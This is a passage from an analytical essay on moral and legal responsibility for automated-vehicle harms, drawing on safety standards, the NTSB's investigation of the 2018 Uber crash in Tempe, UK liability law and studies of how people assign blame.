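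When the driver and the car share control, each may also misinterpret the other. Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid (2020), in *An Enhanced Vehicle Control Model for Highly Automated Driving Safety*, revised an older model of how a driver controls a car to help engineers find such hazards. Monkhouse's University of York thesis, *Controllability in a highly automated driving context* (2020), explains that the new model represents differences between what the human and the machine perceive. For instance, a cruise control may surprise the driver by reacting to a radar reflection from a roadside object. Monkhouse tested a method based on the model on several driving systems, one of them with engineers from the self-driving company Oxbotica. She calls the method a proof of concept that still needs testing in ordinary product development.

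The ratings support the 2018 paper's claim that users lose control, but they don't show that engineers do. As the driver's ability to intervene falls, ISO 26262 requires more from the people who design the car, so their prospective responsibility grows. The D rating doesn't depend on machine learning, since a driverless car that followed only hand-written rules would get it too. But the standard deals with malfunctions, and an automated car can also injure someone when every component works as designed.

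### The gap between what designers want and what they can specify

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019), which Porter co-wrote with five others, addresses that second kind of failure. It describes a "semantic gap" between what designers intend a system to do and the specification they manage to write. "Drive safely through the city" is a clear enough intention, but nobody can turn it into a complete set of requirements.

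They give three causes. The environment is complex and keeps changing, for example when new kinds of transport appear in cities or pedestrians get used to automated cars. The system is also complex and has technical limits, such as incomplete information about its surroundings. And people have transferred decisions to it that used to rely on human judgement, so the specification has to cover situations that a driver would once have handled as they arose.

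Burton and his co-authors argue that machine learning shifts the difficulty to the testing stage. Engineers can train a network on examples of pedestrians without having to define one, but they then have to show that the network has learned what they meant. In the paper's example, a network gives an 83% probability that an object in a video frame is a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human, it gives the same object a 26% probability of being a person and a 67% probability of being a road sign.

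This example is strong evidence that engineers lack detailed understanding of the network, but they can still foresee that some frames will confuse it. The paper lists ways to guard against such errors, including using several kinds of sensor and checking whether a reading is plausible. Engineers can also restrict the car to mapped districts or good weather, forbid overtaking, or have it stop at the roadside when the situation is ambiguous. Each measure makes the car less useful or more expensive, so a company may be tempted to leave that measure out.

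Burton and colleagues nonetheless conclude that with autonomous systems there may be nobody morally responsible for a harm, even in principle. They reason that a car's behaviour can't fully represent its maker's intentions if the maker can't fully state them. This reasoning sets a very high standard for control. Even without a complete specification, the maker decides where the car may drive and how much uncertainty to accept before selling it.

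Porter and her co-authors suggest *reflective equilibrium*, a method associated mainly with the philosopher John Rawls, as a partial remedy for harms that come from the specification. People compare their judgements about particular cases with their general principles and other beliefs, and revise any of these until they are reasonably coherent as a whole.

Suppose an obstacle blocks the lane and a car can only get past by crossing a solid white line. The law forbids this, but a human driver would probably cross when the road was clear, and a car that stops dead may be hit from behind. A design team could include people who understand city driving and the technology, have no financial stake in the answer, and can take legal advice. They would give their initial judgements, test them against their beliefs about the law, the risks and what the car can detect, and run variations in simulation.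 They might then let the car cross under stated conditions, or decide to keep it off such roads. The authors expect this process to exclude far-fetched dilemmas, such as whether a car should kill one person to save five, because designers try to make cars drive cautiously enough to avoid them.

They admit that the method doesn't settle responsibility for harms caused by events after the design phase. The discussions would also need firm limits to keep up with the technology. Ideally, regulators should oversee the process, which would be a big change for most of them.

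The method is also limited because it can only help people decide what they want the car to do. Even if the team agrees that the car must stop for pedestrians, the network may still mistake a pedestrian for a road sign. But the method does improve accountability. A company that has worked through the solid-line case can tell an injured person why the car crossed the line, and it will find it harder to claim later that nobody had thought about it.

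### What newer guidance provides

In 2018, Porter and her co-authors wrote that autonomous systems had no established safety engineering frameworks. That is no longer true, because their colleagues at York first published one in 2022. The current version is *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026).

SACE guides engineers towards a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It has eight stages:

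1. Define where the system will operate, what it will do there and what situations it may meet.
2. Identify the situations in which its decisions could cause harm.
3. Set out how it must operate to avoid that harm.
4. Turn this into safety requirements for the system and its parts.
5. Show that the design can meet them.
6. Find and manage failures that the design itself might introduce.
7. Make sure the system stays safe outside its intended conditions.
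8. Verify that it meets its requirements.

Much of this is the conventional method. Engineers still define a boundary, look for hazards and test, but they have more work at the start because they also have to describe the outside world in enough detail. The category "people" is too coarse for a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, because children and adults differ in ways that affect safety, and "door" is too coarse for an office robot, because some sensors can't detect transparent doors.

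Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that the guidance covers only work done before release, and mostly one system at a time. It offers no legal or ethical advice, and it assumes that somebody has already produced an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe", which is perhaps the hardest part. They also say that nobody can list every situation that might arise on a city street, so engineers can only try to miss as few as possible.

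The standards for cars have a similar weakness. ISO 21448 complements ISO 26262 by covering hazards that occur without any malfunction, for example when a sensor or a learned component isn't good enough for the conditions. In 2019, Burton and his co-authors complained that the work on it concentrated on driver assistance, but the published standard now covers all levels of automation up to full self-driving. Engineers who follow it look for the conditions that make a system behave dangerously, deal with those they know about, and argue that the unknown ones are rare enough.

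Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, object that the standard doesn't say how to set a numerical limit for "rare enough", and that complex systems will always have some unknown conditions. They want engineers to build systems that can withstand surprises, and to keep checking them after release. Their proposal covers only systems that use machine learning for specific tasks. It leaves out designs in which learning handles everything from input to action, because these raise many more unsolved problems. The 2018 paper's claim about lost understanding is probably most accurate for such designs.

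Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, still see gaps to close before AI-based autonomous systems can match the integrity of conventional safety-critical ones. They expect that a combination of new methods "may go some way" towards reducing these gaps.

The evidence supports the paper's claim about lost understanding better than its claim about lost control. In the paper, only the engineers of conventional vehicles have the power to stop a fleet, but a company can also refuse to release an automated fleet, limit it to a few streets, or withdraw it when data from the road contradict the safety case. Uncertainty doesn't remove this power and may be a good reason to use it. If an individual engineer lacks the authority to stop a release, the control lies with the manager or regulator who has that authority.

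## Evidence from crashes, the law and studies of blame

Six months before the workshop that published the 2018 paper, a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian. On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit her at 39 miles per hour. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, where her job was to supervise the software and take over in an emergency.

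### What happened in Tempe

The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, is the US agency that investigates transport accidents. It looks for causes and does not assign fault or blame. Its timeline combines the car's own data with video of the operator:

| Seconds before impact | The software | The operator |
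| --- | --- | --- |
| About 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path and holds back from braking | Looks up at about 1 second |
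| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Uber had also not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

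Uber deliberately included the one-second delay in braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The software used that second to check the hazard while the operator had a chance to take over, but it gave her no warning. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not merely to soften the impact.

Records showed that Vasquez's phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash. Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data did not support this.

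The investigators also found serious failings at Uber:

- Uber switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever its software was driving, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the automatic braking avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.
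- About five months before the crash, it reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.
- It had cameras pointing at the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the videos.
- It had no safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no company-wide safety plan.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment and oversight, and by failing to deal with automation complacency, people's tendency to pay less attention to a machine that seldom fails. The other contributing factors it listed were Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

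### Why only the operator was convicted

*Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* (Wamsley, 2019) reports that, a year after the crash, an Arizona prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Herzberg's family had already settled with the company. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith warned that the prosecutor's letter did not exonerate Uber, and the government could still have charged individual managers or employees.

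Vasquez was the only person convicted. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020, and she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers said that she had been looking at a work messaging program while the show played on another phone. They also argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that her only job was to watch the road. Because Vasquez pleaded guilty, no trial weighed the company's part in the death against hers.

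This is a poor example of Matthias's responsibility gap, which requires that nobody had enough control or knowledge. Uber's training prepared operators for jaywalking pedestrians, and operators reported meeting them, so the company knew about a hazard that its software was not designed to account for. Machine learning may help explain why the software misclassified Herzberg. But people at Uber decided what the software would do after a misclassification, how long it would delay braking and who would be in the car.

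Uber's later changes also show how much control it had. It put a second operator back in each car, monitored operators' attention in real time and moved its radars to a different frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on. In a simulation of the crash, a version of the software from six months later began braking more than four seconds before impact. Some of these improvements may not have been available in March 2018, but Uber could certainly have had a second operator in the car then.

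So the evidence suggests that several people were responsible and that the criminal law was applied to only one of them. For a closely related problem, Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, introduced the term "moral crumple zone", meaning a person who takes the blame for an automated system's behaviour despite having had limited control over it. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains that a car's crumple zone protects the driver, while a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

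The legal counterpart is "liability sink", a term Tom Lawton, a hospital doctor, used with Porter and others in 2024 to describe clinicians who rely on AI. If a doctor follows a program's bad recommendation, the patient may find it easiest to sue the doctor, who then absorbs the liability even though the program was at fault. Porter and colleagues give Vasquez's conviction as a real example of a liability sink.

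The comparison is only partly right, since Vasquez could have prevented the crash by watching the road, and Porter and colleagues accept that she was negligent. But it seems unfair that only she was punished, because Uber had given her a task that people are known to do badly, left her to do it alone and rarely checked on her. This made inattention likely, although streaming a television show goes well beyond a lapse of concentration.

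Porter and colleagues also say that, to be fair, a task given to someone should be clear, suited to the context, achievable with the person's abilities and support, and compatible with their other duties. They say that taking over an automated vehicle instantly is not realistically achievable, so it would be unfair to blame someone merely for failing to do it. The Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* raises the same doubt about Vasquez's case.

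Nobody could have responded usefully to the alert in Tempe, which sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. But Vasquez's job was to watch continuously, not to wait for an alert, and the NTSB's estimate suggests that an attentive operator would have had enough time to respond. The point about instant takeover applies better to a car owner who is allowed to stop watching the road but must agree to take control as soon as the car signals.

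### Safety without a driver

A driverless taxi has no operator in the front seat to blame, though a remote operator could be blamed instead. According to the 2018 paper, engineers owe the public proof that such vehicles are safer than human-driven ones.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, now has strong evidence that its cars are involved in fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer such crashes.

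In the same month, Waymo's cars showed particular weaknesses that a good average can hide. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one for a problem it could not yet fix, according to Carscoops's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026).

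These events also bear on the 2018 paper's claim about control. The engineers may not have expected a car to drive round a police roadblock, but once the company knew, it could take every car off the freeway, and the state could force it to do so.

A lower crash rate doesn't settle who should answer for a particular crash, either. Suppose human drivers would have been involved in 100 injury crashes over some distance, and Waymo's cars are involved in 18 over the same distance. One of the 18 may have happened because another driver ran into a stationary Waymo taxi, another because of a fault the company knew about and didn't fix, and a third because of something nobody could reasonably have foreseen. The total is the same whichever of these causes is most common. The people hurt in the 18 crashes might not have been hurt by human drivers, so they can't all be told that human drivers would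 have been worse for them.

The rate is still morally relevant because it helps to justify putting the cars on the road at all. In the terms of Porter's thesis, it gives the developer and the regulator a good answer when someone asks why they accepted the risk. But it doesn't excuse them if they ignored a known fault.

### Who pays, and who deserves blame

An injured person may care more about compensation than blame. Autonomous systems create a separate problem with compensation, which Burton and colleagues call the liability gap. Under English law, a delivery driver who carelessly injures a pedestrian while working has committed a tort, or civil wrong, and the employer normally has to pay for it too. Under this rule, called vicarious liability, the pedestrian does not have to prove that the employer did anything wrong.

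If the employer replaces the driver with a machine that causes the same injury in the same way, the employer has nothing to be vicariously liable for, because a machine is not a legal person and so cannot commit a tort. The pedestrian can still argue that the employer was careless in choosing, maintaining or monitoring the machine, but an employer that followed the manufacturer's guidance will rarely have been at fault.

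Suing the manufacturer is also difficult. A claim in negligence requires proof of fault. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, the victim does not have to prove fault but must show that the product was defective. The manufacturer has a defence if the defect arose after it supplied the product, which could matter a great deal for a machine that keeps learning. In 2019, Burton and colleagues also doubted that the Act covered software supplied without a physical medium.

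They point out that this gives companies a reason to replace workers with machines even when the machines are more dangerous. They want the law to be "tech neutral", so that a company faces the same liability for the same risk whether it uses a worker or a machine. To achieve this, they would treat the machine as if it were a person, but only to make its user vicariously liable. In *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose a broader change, replacing the search for a cause with strict or no-fault liability when nobody can separate the human's contribution from the AI's.

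For cars, Britain had already dealt with much of the compensation problem. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays the victim when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes on to assign duties to particular people and companies:

- An *authorised self-driving entity*, typically the manufacturer or software developer, answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. It commits a crime if it gives false safety information or withholds information that it has to provide.
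- A licensed *operator* has duties for journeys on which nobody in the vehicle is in charge.
- A *user-in-charge*, someone in the vehicle who is in a position to take control, has immunity from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives itself. That person remains responsible for matters such as insurance, and must take over when the vehicle properly asks.

The Act requires the vehicle to give the user enough time to take over, which largely meets Porter's objection to instant takeover. But the immunity would not have helped Vasquez, because it covers only vehicles the government has authorised as able to drive safely without someone watching, and Uber's prototype needed a person to watch it. Safety drivers in British trials could therefore still become liability sinks.

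The Act is coming into force in stages. In June 2025 the government said that it would allow small commercial pilots of driverless taxis and bus-like services from spring 2026, and that it planned to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

These rules make it much clearer whom to pursue after a crash, but they don't show who deserves blame. An insurer pays for an injury that it did nothing to cause. A user-in-charge who sees the car heading for a child and has time to brake, but does nothing, may be immune from prosecution and still deserve a great deal of blame. Parliament can assign liability to compensate victims or to give companies an incentive to be careful, and both can be good reasons even where everyone involved took proper care.

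### Whom people blame

Edmond Awad and colleagues also tested how people assign blame in such cases. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), they asked participants about hypothetical crashes in which a car under shared control killed a pedestrian. One driver was in primary control and a second could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine shared control and both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less.

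The second result concerns a situation like the Tempe crash, where the software and the operator both failed. Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might be too lenient towards faulty automation and that legislation might regulate it better. Vasquez's case never reached a jury, so it does not test their prediction.

Two master's students, Frederike Lüttich and Jule Rüterbories, published a smaller study on The Experimental Philosophy Blog in 2025. Each of their 420 German participants read one version of a story about a car approaching a pedestrian on a foggy road. The students varied whether a human or a computer was driving, whether the car hit the pedestrian or swerved into a wall, and whether the pedestrian was crossing legally. They then asked whether the driver, or the self-driving car itself, was morally responsible.

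About 58% of participants held the human driver responsible, and 44% the self-driving car. The outcome made a larger difference. Across both kinds of car, 70% held the driver or car responsible when the pedestrian died, but only 34% did when the crash into the wall killed the person in the car. The questionnaire did not ask about the manufacturer, so a participant who answered "no" for the self-driving car may have thought that its maker was responsible or that nobody was.

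In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024), Markus Kneer and Markus Christen used Sparrow's example of an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. Participants in the United States, Japan and Germany were quite willing to hold the weapon itself morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans who worked with it. This does not necessarily conflict with Awad's results, because in his shared-control cases the human had also made a clear mistake.

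All three studies suggest that many people assign some responsibility to machines, which most philosophers in this debate think is an error. Porter and colleagues, for example, say that AI systems can't be morally responsible because they can't choose to act differently. But some participants may have meant only that the car caused the death, and a yes-or-no question can't show whether they also meant that it was morally responsible.

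Results like these help predict how the public or a jury will react, and they may help explain how an operator comes to take the blame for a whole company. They don't show whether the operator deserves that blame, because people may be swayed by who was closest to the accident or how badly it ended. Even if every survey participant blamed Vasquez alone, we would still need evidence of the kind the NTSB collected to establish what Uber's managers knew and could have done.
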